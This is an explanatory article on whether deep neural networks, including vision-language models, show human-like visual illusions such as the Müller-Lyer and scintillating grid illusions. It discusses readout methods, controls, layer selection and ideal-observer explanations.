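# Visual illusions in deep networks: what a match with human vision shows, and what ties a benchmark to a mechanism

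## Background: illusions, deep networks and the question in dispute

A visual illusion is a systematic difference between how something looks and what a simple measurement of it shows. For example, two lines may look unequal but have the same length when measured with a ruler. Deep neural networks (DNNs), the many-layered systems behind most image recognition today, sometimes make similar errors. When a network is shown a classic illusion figure, its estimate of a line's length or a patch's shade of grey may shift in the same direction as human perception. This agreement is an illusion match. Vision scientists disagree about what such a match shows. Some take it as a clue to why people have illusions. Others object that it explains little while nobody knows what computation produces the illusion in the network or, for many illusions, in the brain.

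### Three figures

The Müller-Lyer figure, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889, consists of two equal lines with short fins at their ends. On one line the fins spread outward, like the feathers on an arrow's tail. On the other they fold back over the line, like arrowheads. The line with the outward fins looks longer. The line is the *target*, the part of the figure that the observer judges, and the fins are the *inducer*, the surrounding part that distorts the judgement. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) reports that Müller-Lyer got similar effects with curves instead of straight fins, and later with equal lines flanked by longer or shorter ones. In 1901 the anthropologist W.H.R. Rivers measured the illusion by giving observers a version with a sliding part, which they moved until the two lines looked equal. The remaining difference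 in length was the size of the illusion.

Simultaneous contrast is an illusion of lightness, the shade of grey a surface appears to have. Two small squares of the same grey sit on different backgrounds, one dark and one light, and the square on the dark background looks lighter. The squares are called the targets and the backgrounds the inducers.

The Kanizsa triangle, named after the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, consists of three black discs, each with a wedge missing. In the version that *Dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) are susceptible to the Kanizsa's triangle illusion* describes, the wedges are 60 degrees wide and the discs sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. When the wedges face inward and their edges line up, people see a solid triangle whose sides run across blank paper. The triangle also looks slightly lighter than its background, an effect that *A cortical edge-integration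 model of object-based lightness computation* says needs its own explanation. If the discs are rotated so that the edges no longer line up, the triangle disappears. The discs are called the inducers, and the target is the blank region between them, where the observer judges whether there is an edge or a surface.

Psychologists call the sides of this triangle illusory contours and the process that supplies them modal completion. In a related and more common process, amodal completion, a person perceives a whole cat even though a fence post hides its middle. Many researchers suspect that one mechanism produces both kinds of completion. But the evidence from brains is mixed, and so is the evidence on whether networks show illusory contours, as Salvatella, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2026) report in *Seeing what is not there*.

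Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, settled for defining illusions as systematic discrepancies from simple measurements with rulers, photometers, clocks and the like. He had considered defining them as departures from reality, but physics describes a world so unlike its appearance that nearly all perception would then count as illusory. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, argues that the word has no coherent definition, since too many different things can serve as the "reality" from which perception is supposed to depart. He would reclassify most illusions as ordinary consequences of how perception works or as products of artificial and impoverished displays. He may well be right that illusions do not form a natural kind, but people and networks can still be compared, because the comparison needs only a measured property of the target and a response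 that departs from it when the inducer is present.

### Why illusions count as evidence

An observer who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. In an influential 1983 argument, the philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded from this that vision must work largely independently of what a person believes. Gregory drew the milder conclusion that perception and deliberate thought rely on largely separate stores of knowledge, which is unsurprising because perception has to deliver an answer in a fraction of a second, while thought can take minutes or years. On either view, an illusion differs from a careless mistake because it persists after the observer knows the truth. The encyclopedia article *Perceptual illusions* (2020) adds that illusions are similar across people and stable over time, which makes them convenient to study, although their strength varies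 a good deal from person to person.

The other reason for studying illusions is that they may expose assumptions that normally help. The German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz held in the 1860s that seeing is a kind of unconscious inference, in which the brain goes beyond what the eyes deliver. The brain has to do this to judge how light or dark a surface is. The light that reaches the eye from a surface, its luminance L, is the product of the illumination I that falls on the surface and the share R that the surface reflects, so L = I × R. A dark grey card that reflects 30 per cent of a light of strength 100 sends 30 units to the eye, and so does a paler card that reflects 60 per cent of a light of strength 50. No system, biological or artificial, can tell from the 30 units alone which card it was. As *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*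 explains, the visual system must compare regions of the image and bring in prior assumptions, but researchers dispute which comparisons and assumptions it uses.

On one common reading, simultaneous contrast is a side effect of such a comparison. Dark surroundings often go with dim light, and a surface that sends 30 units to the eye in dim light must be fairly pale. Judging a surface by its surroundings in this way works well when the illumination differs, but it misleads when two backgrounds are printed on one evenly lit page. In *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions*, Edward Adelson accepts that the effect can be seen as a "quirky failure of perception" but finds such failures revealing.

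Gregory explained the Müller-Lyer figure in a similar way. A line with outward fins casts the same image on the eye as the far corner of a room, and a line with inward fins casts the same image as the near corner of a building. The visual system enlarges things it takes to be far away, to make up for their small images. On flat paper the two lines are equally far away, so this correction distorts their apparent length. As support, he cited an experiment in which the distortion vanished once observers saw the figure in true depth. For the Kanizsa triangle, he suggested that the visual system "postulates" a nearer surface, because a white triangle lying over three whole discs would account for the surprising gaps in them.

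These accounts are attractive, but none is settled. Amir and Firestone list several rival explanations for the Müller-Lyer figure alone. One is that the visual system averages over the whole figure, which is longer when the fins point outward. Another is that fine detail is lost, as in a blurred photograph, and a third is that eye movements overshoot the ends of the line. Each has some experimental support, and researchers increasingly suspect that several mechanisms produce the effect together. Researchers have been trying to explain simultaneous contrast for more than a century. MIT News described experiments by neuroscientist Pawan Sinha's team that place the effect before the visual cortex, possibly in the retina. If so, the effect doesn't require anything as elaborate as reasoning about lamps and shadows.

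Gregory also saw that similar distortions can have different causes. In the café wall illusion, rows of dark and light tiles, each row shifted against the next, look like long wedges although the rows are parallel. The wedges disappear when the thin "mortar" lines between the rows are brighter than the light tiles or darker than the dark ones. Gregory therefore attributed the illusion to disturbed signals early in vision, rather than to the misplaced correction for depth that he thought caused the Müller-Lyer effect. It took a change to the figure to tell the two causes apart. Telling causes apart is even harder when comparing human vision with a machine.

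### Four kinds of network

A DNN consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, transforms the result and passes it on. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does. A training procedure adjusts the weights automatically over many examples to reduce some measure of error. DNNs resemble the brain only loosely, and Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, advise readers to take the "neural" in the name with more than a grain of salt. The networks used in research on illusions differ mainly in the task they were trained on.

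In image classification, the most familiar task, the network receives a photograph and scores it for each of a fixed list of categories, such as "teapot" or "beagle". The training procedure compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. AlexNet, the network that started the current era in 2012, learned in this way from 1.2 million photographs. When tested on 50,000 new ones with 1,000 possible labels, it left the correct label out of its five best guesses 16.4 per cent of the time, against 25.8 per cent for the previous year's competition winner, which was not a DNN. Later networks brought the figure below 1 per cent. Many classifiers are convolutional, which means that they slide small filters across the image and build up from local patterns. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other from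 the start. Neither kind of classifier is trained to judge length or lightness, so a researcher testing one for the Müller-Lyer illusion must first find a way to get a length out of it.

A network trained to restore images outputs a picture. The researcher spoils a clean photograph with noise, blur or deletions and trains the network to return the original. The error is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the original, so no human labels are necessary. To do well, the network must learn regularities of ordinary scenes, for instance that neighbouring points usually have similar colours and that edges tend to continue. Diffusion image generators grew out of the same idea. They learn to remove noise in many small steps and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Because the output is a picture, researchers studying lightness illusions can read off the grey that the network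 gives to the target. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites human-like brightness shifts in diffusion models, and illusions of filled-in surfaces in networks that learned to rebuild images from their edges.

Video prediction networks receive a few frames of video and predict the next one. The actual next frame is the right answer, so these networks also need no labels for training. Good predictions require some sensitivity to how objects move and how one object hides another. Some of these networks are based on predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which higher stages send predictions to lower stages, which send back only the errors. Neuroscientists are interested in such networks for that reason, and also because what a child sees is more like video than a set of captioned photographs.

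A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. One part converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, which a language model then processes along with the words of the question. The VLM learns from vast amounts of text and of images paired with text. It is the easiest kind of network to question, since a researcher can ask it which of two lines is longer. But its answers are perhaps the hardest to interpret, because its training text is likely to include many descriptions of famous illusions and the correct answers to them.

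### Benchmarks, and what they measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different systems. The contest that AlexNet won, for example, scored entries against correct labels. Benchmarks for models of human vision instead measure how closely a network's responses match those of people, including their mistakes, or match recordings from brains. Brain-Score combines several comparisons of both kinds into a ranking of models. The MindSet: Vision toolbox supplies images from 30 psychological findings, including the Müller-Lyer illusion and simultaneous contrast.

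A high score on such a benchmark shows that a network's outputs resemble the human data on those items. How much more it shows depends on what one means by working in the same way, and here most authors use a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr separated three sets of questions about any system that processes information, which Boza quotes in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is an appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level, which Marr also called representational, covers how the system represents its input and output and the steps it takes from one to the other. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The levels are different kinds of analysis of one system, and Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn against picturing them as larger and smaller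 pieces of a brain.

An answer at one level leaves much open at the others. Marr and Poggio distinguished four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* and called them "nearly independent". Suppose that a person and a network both overestimate the length of the Müller-Lyer line with outward fins. Both may be performing the same computation, estimating the sizes of objects from flat images. Their procedures would still differ if the person's visual system corrects for depth, as Gregory thought, and the network averages over the whole figure. Their physical parts certainly differ, since one runs on cells and the other on chips. Saying that the two share a "mechanism", meaning the parts, operations and organisation that produce the effect, therefore tells the reader very little unless one also says how much detail the description includes.

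Wichmann and Geirhos draw a related distinction between statistical and mechanistic models. A statistical model produces the right outputs for given inputs, while a mechanistic model also includes a causal account of how the inputs lead to the outputs. In 2023 they judged DNNs to be statistical models at best, because the methods for explaining a network's decisions had not matured.

### The two questions

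Researchers disagree about what it shows when a network and people err in the same direction. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, suggest that brains and networks work under similar pressures, with limited and ambiguous input, and may arrive at similar shortcuts. A match could then help to explain why an illusion exists even if the network works quite differently from the brain. Critics reply that dissimilar processes can produce similar errors, a dispute that filled much of a 2023 exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) raise a different doubt in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*. They call the modelling of illusions possibly premature, because nobody yet knows which illusions reflect something essential to vision and which are idiosyncratic failures that a good model may leave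 out. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, argue instead that a network offered as a model of human vision should show the illusions that people have, even unexplained ones, and that the conditions under which it does so may help to explain them.

The other, practical question is what a benchmark must contain to test the process behind an illusion and not only a resemblance in the results. One approach is to test models on many varied images, in the hope that a model that predicts human or brain responses to enough of them must work somewhat as humans do. Biscione and colleagues instead want experiments with images that differ in one chosen respect and tests that a false claim would probably fail. Another approach is to intervene on the network itself. Salvatella and colleagues removed particular kinds of connection and counted how many Kanizsa-type shapes the network still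 detected.

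## What it means for a network to have an illusion

A photo classifier has no output for which Müller-Lyer line looks longer, so testing it for the illusion requires a *readout*, a procedure that turns the network's activity or output into a measure of length. The result can depend on the readout. Jang and Sinha (2025), in *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, studied illusions of size in networks trained on photographs. When they measured how strongly units responded at the target's location, the responses followed the target's physical size and were unaffected by its surroundings. When they trained decoders on the pattern of activity across many units, illusion-like effects appeared in the deeper layers. These results are preliminary, but they show why the claim that a network has an illusion is incomplete unless it specifies the readout.

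### How researchers measure an illusion in people

Rivers measured the Müller-Lyer illusion by adjustment, which is still a standard method. In a keyboard version of this method, 13 men matched a finned line to a plain one (Zhang and Yoshida, 2024, *Exploring Deep Neural Networks in Simulating Human Vision through Five Optical Illusions*). The *point of subjective equality* is the physical difference at which two targets look the same.

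Researchers can also find this point from many quick choices. They pair a finned line with plain lines of various lengths and plot how often the observer calls the plain line longer. The curve climbs from near 0 to near 100 per cent. Where it crosses 50 per cent, the observer cannot tell the lengths apart.

Dividing by the true length gives the illusion's magnitude as a percentage:

magnitude = (length of matching plain line − true length of finned line) ÷ true length × 100

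If a 100 mm line with outward fins looks as long as a plain 120 mm line, the magnitude is +20 per cent. If the same line with inward fins looks as long as a plain 90 mm line, the magnitude is −10 per cent.

### Five readouts

Illusions are easiest to test for in networks that output images. The researcher feeds in an illusion figure, lets the network restore it and compares the pixel values of the two targets in the output. In simultaneous contrast, both squares are the same grey in the input, so the network's response matches human vision if the square on the dark background is lighter in the output. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions*, report human-like responses in networks trained to remove noise, remove blur or correct colours for the lighting. The method suits lightness and colour better than length, since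 a restored line normally ends where the original did. It can also miss illusion signals that don't affect the output, which Ranka and Chopra (2026) found inside such networks in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*.

Another readout uses internal activity directly. The researcher shows the network one or more images and records the activity of every unit in a layer as a list of numbers. The measure can be the size of the responses at the target, as in Jang and Sinha's first analysis, or the distance between the lists for two images. One common distance adds up the absolute differences unit by unit, Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|. Another, cosine distance, compares the pattern of the two lists regardless of their overall size. Both distances measure how differently the network responds to two images, and neither requires further training. But they cover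 the whole image, including the fins, when the question concerns only the line.

A trained decoder avoids this problem. The researcher freezes the network and trains a small extra network, the decoder, to estimate, say, line length from the activity in one layer. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Biscione and colleagues supply training images in which the fins are scattered away from the line. The researcher then shows the network the intact figure, and the decoder estimates the line's length. For lightness, they use pictures of 20 overlapping grey shapes with a small white arrow pointing at one pixel. The decoder learns to estimate the grey level of that pixel, and the researcher can then place the arrow anywhere on an illusion figure. But the estimate depends on the decoder as well as on the network.

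Researchers can test some networks by looking for a shift in their classifications. A researcher might train a network to label which of two plain lines is longer, then give it equal lines with fins and count the labels. Salvatella and colleagues used networks that find shapes in an image and outline them. They counted an illusory shape as detected when the area shared by the shape and the network's outline was at least 90 per cent of the area the two covered together. The best network in their main comparison detected 27.8 per cent of the shapes. In 123 control images, where people generally see no illusory shape, none of the networks outlined one, although they found nearly all the crosses drawn there. This readout relies on an output that the network learned to produce, but each answer is only a yes or a no, so measuring an illusion's magnitude takes many graded figures.

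VLMs can answer questions about a picture, so the wording of the question becomes part of the readout. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two Claude models, each with and without extended reasoning, on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked for the physical fact, such as which line is "actually longer", the models gave the illusory answer at most 13 per cent of the time. When Watanabe told them the truth and asked how the picture looked even so, they gave it 71 to 89 per cent of the time. The phrase "even so" may explain part of that rise, because it invites an answer other than "same", and the models may also have learned from text what people report.

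A model's verbal answers can disagree with what a decoder reads from its internal activity. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a figure with a short slanting line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. The line points at the top dot, but people usually pick one nearer the middle. Decoders trained on the image-processing part of the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B located the correct dot with an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. Whether the model has the illusion therefore depends on whether we judge it by its answers or by the activity from which it produced them.

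### Ward's matching test

In *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, Ward (2019) gave nearly the same task to people and to VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. People saw an illusion figure above two plain items and picked the item that matched the figure's target. One item had the target's true size and the other was larger or smaller. Ward gave the network the figure and the items as separate images and recorded the activity in a late layer, just before the labels. The item whose activity had the smaller cosine distance from the figure's counted as the network's choice. Ward then measured the illusion's magnitude from the 50 per cent point of each choice curve.

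Besides the Müller-Lyer figure, Ward tested the Ebbinghaus illusion (a circle ringed by smaller or larger circles), the Ponzo illusion (two equal lines drawn across a pair of converging lines) and the vertical-horizontal illusion (a vertical line that looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length).

| Figure and target | People | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, outward fins | +22% | −5% |
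| Müller-Lyer, inward fins | −16% | −37% |
| Ebbinghaus, small surrounding circles | +9% | +59% |
| Ebbinghaus, large surrounding circles | −8% | +49% |
| Ponzo, upper line | +24% | no 50% point |
| Vertical-horizontal, vertical line | +1% | poor fit |

(Ward labels the figures by where the arrowheads point, so her "outward" is "inward" in this table. The −5 per cent also appears under "outward" in her text, evidently a slip.)

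Ward concluded that the network showed the Müller-Lyer illusion but not the others, though her numbers are less clear-cut. The network's choices put both Müller-Lyer lines below their true length, so its error for outward fins is the opposite of the human one. Only the gap between the two versions resembles human vision, at 32 percentage points against 38 in people. By that standard, the network also orders the two Ebbinghaus versions as people do, with a gap of 10 points against 17, but Ward counted this only as some ability to tell them apart.

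A matched control, such as the same line with its fins detached, would have helped. If the network's estimate for that line had been −21 per cent, the fins would have shifted the estimate by 16 points in each direction, fairly close to the human result. If it had been −5 per cent, only the inward fins would have had any effect.

Ward also acknowledged that she could tell people to attend to the horizontal line but could not tell the network to do so. The network may have responded to the size of the whole display, which would explain why it overestimated both Ebbinghaus circles. But that should also have made it overestimate both Müller-Lyer lines, and it underestimated them. The vertical-horizontal test fails because the method hardly produced the illusion in people, so there was nothing for the network to match.

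### The scintillating grid

In the scintillating grid, white discs sit where grey bars cross on a black background, and dark smudges seem to flicker inside the discs. Sun and Dekel (2021), in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, looked for a similar response in the classifiers VGG-19 and ResNet-101. They used a grid with white discs as the reference and darkened the discs to black in 20 equal steps. At each step, they measured how far the network's activity was from its activity for the reference by summing the unit-by-unit differences in a late layer.

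Each step takes the image further from the reference in terms of pixels, so the distance should keep growing. But if the white discs already register as partly black, a grid with black discs should be closer to the reference than one with grey discs, and the distance should rise and then fall. In VGG-19, the average distance across 375 versions of the grid peaked at a disc luminance of 0.45, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and was lower for darker discs. The researchers defined the strength of the effect as the drop from this peak.

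The controls make this a better test than the peak alone. Wavy bars and oversized discs, which weaken the illusion in people, also weakened the effect in the network. The drop was absent on average when the bars were shifted away from the discs or removed, and for natural photographs, though some images that give people no illusion did produce it.

Another possible explanation is that the image differs most from the reference because the grey discs blend into the grey bars and lose their shape. To prevent this, Sun and Dekel drew a thin pale border around each disc, and they ran further tests with other borders and backgrounds. They concluded that loss of contrast or shape does not fully explain the effect, so it could still explain part of it.

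The human data are limited to the two authors' own ratings of one version of the grid. Their ratings reached half their maximum at a luminance of 0.45, compared with 0.3 for VGG-19 and 0.2 for ResNet-101. In people, the smudges also depend on eye movements, but the networks received still images.

The effect has held up. Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025), in *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, found it in 41 of 51 networks. They subtracted each network's response to the control images. This was a sensible change because at least one network's response rose and fell similarly for the controls. They also compared each network's activity between every pair of disc luminances and found quite different patterns among networks that had passed the test.

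### Direction, magnitude and curve

An illusion match, as defined here, is only a match in direction. This standard is easy to meet, because a bias can go only two ways and an arbitrary one will agree with people about half the time. Some figures make it even easier. In the test by Watanabe and colleagues, the correct dot was at the top of the column, so every possible error was in the human direction. Their index runs from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the bottom one. People averaged 4.15, and the five models scored between 4.91 and 7.78. Three of the five scored between 4.9 and 5.2, close to the 5 that a model would score by always choosing the middle dot. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future figures put the correct dot in the middle of the column.

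Matching a magnitude is harder, since there are many wrong values and few right ones. Matching a curve across several inducer strengths is harder still. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes figures with separate settings for the strength of the inducer and the real difference between the targets, both of which are needed to measure such a curve. Varying the real difference at one strength locates the point of subjective equality, and repeating this at other strengths traces the curve.

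Curves with an unusual shape are the best evidence of a human-like illusion. In the tilt illusion, a patch of stripes lies on a background of stripes at another angle. According to Biscione and colleagues, a human-like model's estimate of the patch's angle should shift away from the background's angle, most strongly when the two differ by about 20 degrees, and slightly towards it when they differ by 70 to 80 degrees. A network that merely averaged the two angles would produce only the shift towards the background. A curve that just rises with inducer strength is much weaker evidence, because a stronger inducer also changes the image more, and almost any measure of activity may rise with the size of that change.

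### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains a separate decoder to estimate line length from each of four layers of a network. Every test line is 100 pixels long. "Typical error" is the average size of a decoder's errors on single control images, which have scattered fins.

| Layer | Controls: mean estimate | Controls: typical error | Outward fins | Inward fins | Outward minus inward |
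|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 101 | −1 |
| 15 | 103 | 4 | 112 | 98 | +14 |
| 25 | 101 | 5 | 95 | 106 | −11 |
| 35 | 118 | 60 | 170 | 60 | +110 |

At layer 15 the decoder overestimates even the control lines, by 3 pixels on average. The bias due to the fins is the estimate for the finned line minus the estimate for the controls. For outward fins this is 112 − 103 = +9 pixels, and for inward fins it is 98 − 103 = −5 pixels. Both biases are in the same direction as in human vision, and the two finned estimates differ by 14 per cent of the true length. Without the controls, the researcher would have reported biases of +12 and −2 pixels.

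Layer 5 shows almost no illusion. A gap of one pixel could still be statistically significant if the researcher tested thousands of images, so the size of an effect matters more than its p-value. At layer 25 the illusion is reversed. Layer 35 has by far the largest effect, but its decoder misjudges the length of ordinary control lines by 60 pixels, so it barely measures length. A researcher who reported only the layer with the largest effect would pick this one. Biscione and colleagues call choosing a layer this way uninformative. Many of their own decoders failed on the illusion figures, and some estimated negative sizes.

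A small error on the controls is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network has an illusion. The decoder was not trained on lines with strokes attached to their ends, and it may make errors on them for that reason alone. Useful extra controls would be lines with short upright bars at their ends and a decoder trained on the raw pixels. If the pixel decoder shows the same bias, the network may have contributed nothing to it.

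### Choosing the layer

If a researcher tests fifty layers for a human-like bias, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the figure is not exact, but a bias found in only one of the fifty layers could easily be a false alarm.

To guard against this, Ranka and Chopra named three layers of a denoising network before looking at the results. They also shuffled the labels of the two targets 10,000 times, each time recording the largest effect among 246 combinations of layer and noise level. The largest effect with the real labels was greater than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). One of the layers named in advance also showed an effect, though the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.028).

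The profile across layers is also useful evidence. In the 2021 study by Sun and Dekel, the effect in VGG-19 was near zero in the early layers, grew through the middle ones and then stayed level, which is more convincing than an isolated spike. But the profile depends on the measure. An earlier preprint, *ImageNet-trained deep neural network exhibits illusion-like response to the Scintillating Grid* (Sun and Dekel, 2019), used black discs as the reference and measured departures from a straight line. With that measure, the effect started late, vanished at one layer and came back.

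If another layer shows the opposite bias, the researcher needs a reason to prefer one of them. Sometimes the network's output provides one. Watanabe and colleagues estimated the leading answer at each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's language model. The correct dot, number 1, led around layers 35 to 45, but number 5 led by the final layer. The final layer is the better choice here because it produces the model's answer. A photo classifier has no output that reports length, so its output gives no such reason to prefer a layer. The researcher can then report only that the bias changes sign with depth, unless they have shown which layer affects what the network does or named in advance the layer that should correspond to a given stage of human vision.

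Untrained networks may also show a bias. Ranka and Chopra drew the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures at ten strengths, and the signal in their trained network followed the strength almost perfectly. The signal in untrained networks did so nearly as well, with rank correlations around 0.95, but the direction of the effect depended on the random starting weights. Training therefore explains little of the steady rise, and only a consistent direction could be evidence of something learned. If untrained networks consistently shared the human direction, that would still be an illusion match, but the explanation would have to lie in the image or in how the network is built, rather than in experience with natural scenes.

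### Biased response and perception

None of these readouts shows that a network *perceives* an illusion, if perceiving means having an experience in which one line looks longer. Sun and Dekel point out that even in people, a biased response or a change in neural activity need not indicate a change in experience. They therefore write of an "illusion-like response geometry", and Ward puts "perceive" in quotation marks.

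A claim between the two is that the network uses the biased estimate in its later processing. A decoder cannot establish this, because it shows only that someone can extract a length from the activity, which the network itself may never do.

A biased response is enough for a comparison with human vision, because the human data are also responses, such as key presses and choices between lines. The point of subjective equality is calculated from these responses without any theory of experience. A study does need to state which inducer and control it compared, where in the network and by what readout it measured the response, and how far the response moved in the human direction. Ward, for example, measured VGG19's response in a late layer by cosine distance, without a neutral control, and found that changing the fins from inward to outward raised the matched length by 32 percentage points,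 compared with 38 in people.

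## The argument that a match can explain why an illusion exists

The most ambitious use of an illusion match is to explain why people have the illusion at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers trained a network on an ordinary visual task, with natural images and no illusion figures.
2. The network shows the illusion.
3. Networks that learned a different task, learned from different images or learned nothing do not show it.
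4. So the illusion is a by-product of solving that task on such images, and it may be a by-product of the same thing in people.

The argument explains the illusion at Marr's computational level. On this account, a good solution to a problem that a visual system has to solve also produces the error. The network and the brain need not share circuitry or even a procedure, because an explanation at this level leaves the algorithm and its implementation largely open.

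*Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs, 2023) defends this use of networks in general. It proposes training networks on tasks that people perform and looking at when the networks come to resemble people. If a feature of human perception appears in networks optimised for a task, the task's demands may be why people have it. Such questions are hard to study in people, because nobody can rerun evolution or raise a child on altered images, whereas retraining a network is comparatively easy.

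### An ideal observer that makes mistakes

The theory behind the argument is older than today's deep networks. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) set out to show that several motion illusions are what an ideal observer would see, meaning a system that makes the best possible guess from uncertain evidence. In one of these illusions, faint stripes appear to drift more slowly than bold stripes moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

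Their observer assumes that its measurements of the image contain random noise and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The second assumption is a *prior*, an expectation that the observer holds before looking at the image. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. Let X and Y stand for how steeply the brightness changes across and up the image at a given point, and T for how quickly it changes there over time. The best guess is then the horizontal velocity u and vertical velocity w that make this quantity as small as possible:

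Σ(X·u + Y·w + T)² + k(u² + w²)

The first part measures how badly a velocity fits the changes in the image, summed over all points in the image. The second part penalizes speed. The penalty's weight, k, is the model's only adjustable number. It equals the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior, so the penalty matters more when the measurements are noisy or the observer expects very slow movement.

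For vertical stripes drifting sideways at a true speed s, the solution reduces to:

u = s × ΣX² ÷ (ΣX² + k)

Suppose the stripes move at 10 degrees per second, ΣX² is 9 and k is 1. The estimate is 10 × 9/10, or 9 degrees per second. Cutting the contrast to a third makes every brightness slope a third as steep, so ΣX² falls to 1 and the estimate drops to 10 × 1/2, or 5 degrees per second. The stripes still move at 10 degrees per second, but the fainter image provides weaker evidence of movement, so the prior pulls the estimate further towards zero.

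The same model also predicts errors of direction. When a thin, slanted rhombus slides to the right at low contrast, people see it slide diagonally. A single edge gives information only about movement at right angles to itself, and the edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they mostly give information about the same diagonal movement. Suppose that the perpendiculars to the edges point 40 and 60 degrees below the horizontal, and that at high contrast k is a hundredth of the summed squared slope along each edge. The formula then predicts movement 4 degrees below the horizontal at high contrast, and 44 degrees below at a tenth of that contrast. A fat rhombus has edges that point in very different directions, and people see it move sideways at either contrast, much as the model predicts.

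Weiss and colleagues compared the model with published data on moving stripes and lines, and with the judgements of three people who watched rhombuses of various shapes. For the rhombuses, the qualitative predictions held when they varied k over a hundredfold range, so the illusions follow from the assumptions and not from careful tuning. The simple version did not capture exactly how apparent speed depends on contrast. The researchers also had no direct evidence that the prior was right, and they left open how a brain would carry out the calculation. In a commentary in the same issue, Geisler nevertheless took the result as a sign that some "seemingly idiosyncratic" illusions are what a rational perceptual system would produce.

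For many visual tasks, nobody can write down the ideal observer. A trained network is a substitute, because training also searches for the response with the smallest average error. If the network shows an illusion, the illusion may therefore be a result of minimizing average error.

### Networks that restore photographs

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* describes three tiny networks, one for removing noise, one for removing blur and one for correcting for the lighting. Each had a single hidden layer of eight filters, each five pixels wide. The noise and blur networks learned from 50,000 photographs. The researchers then gave each network five lightness illusions. Some produce assimilation, where the target looks more like its surroundings than it is, and others produce contrast, where it looks less like them.

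| Greyscale figure | Removing noise | Removing blur | Correcting for lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon (grey squares within a grid) | as in people | reversed | reversed |
| Hong-Shevell (a grey ring among other rings) | as in people | as in people | as in people |
| White (grey bars on stripes) | as in people, weaker | as in people | as in people |
| Luminance gradient (grey discs on a shaded background) | as in people, weaker | as in people | as in people |
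| Chevreul (a staircase of even grey bands that look uneven) | no match | as in people | no match |

The networks agreed with people in 11 of the 15 cases. Smoothing an image produces assimilation and sharpening it produces contrast, so the researchers tested whether two conventional image-processing methods, one for each, would do as well. The smoothing method reproduced the Hong-Shevell illusion, an assimilation effect, but not the luminance gradient illusion, a contrast effect. The sharpening method did the reverse. The networks that removed noise and blur reproduced both illusions.

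However, the results also depended on the network's architecture and the size of the targets. Adding shortcut connections between the layers of a deeper noise-removing network eliminated the greyscale Dungeon and gradient effects in nearly every version. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring points, reversed the Dungeon effect. With very wide filters, shrinking the Dungeon targets from four pixels to three turned assimilation into contrast. An explanation that mentions only the task and the photographs therefore omits factors that can determine whether the illusion appears.

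In a follow-up paper, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues looked for the reason behind the matches. They trained networks with two or four hidden layers to remove noise, blur or both, and reported agreement with human vision in around 80 per cent of cases. The networks were nearly linear. Multiplying the input's pixel values by a single matrix reproduced about 94 per cent of the response of the network they examined most closely.

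The researchers then computed the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the patterns it changes only in strength. The eigenvectors were waves that alternated between light and dark, pink and green, or yellow-orange and blue. Human vision also encodes colour in roughly similar opposed pairs. The network blurred colour more than it blurred light and dark, and people likewise see fine detail much better in brightness than in colour. The network developed these properties without being trained to have them, because a restorer does best when it preserves the patterns that are strong in natural photographs and suppresses those in which noise dominates. To check that the result did not depend on quirks of internet photographs, the researchers trained further networks on calibrated images and found similar filters.

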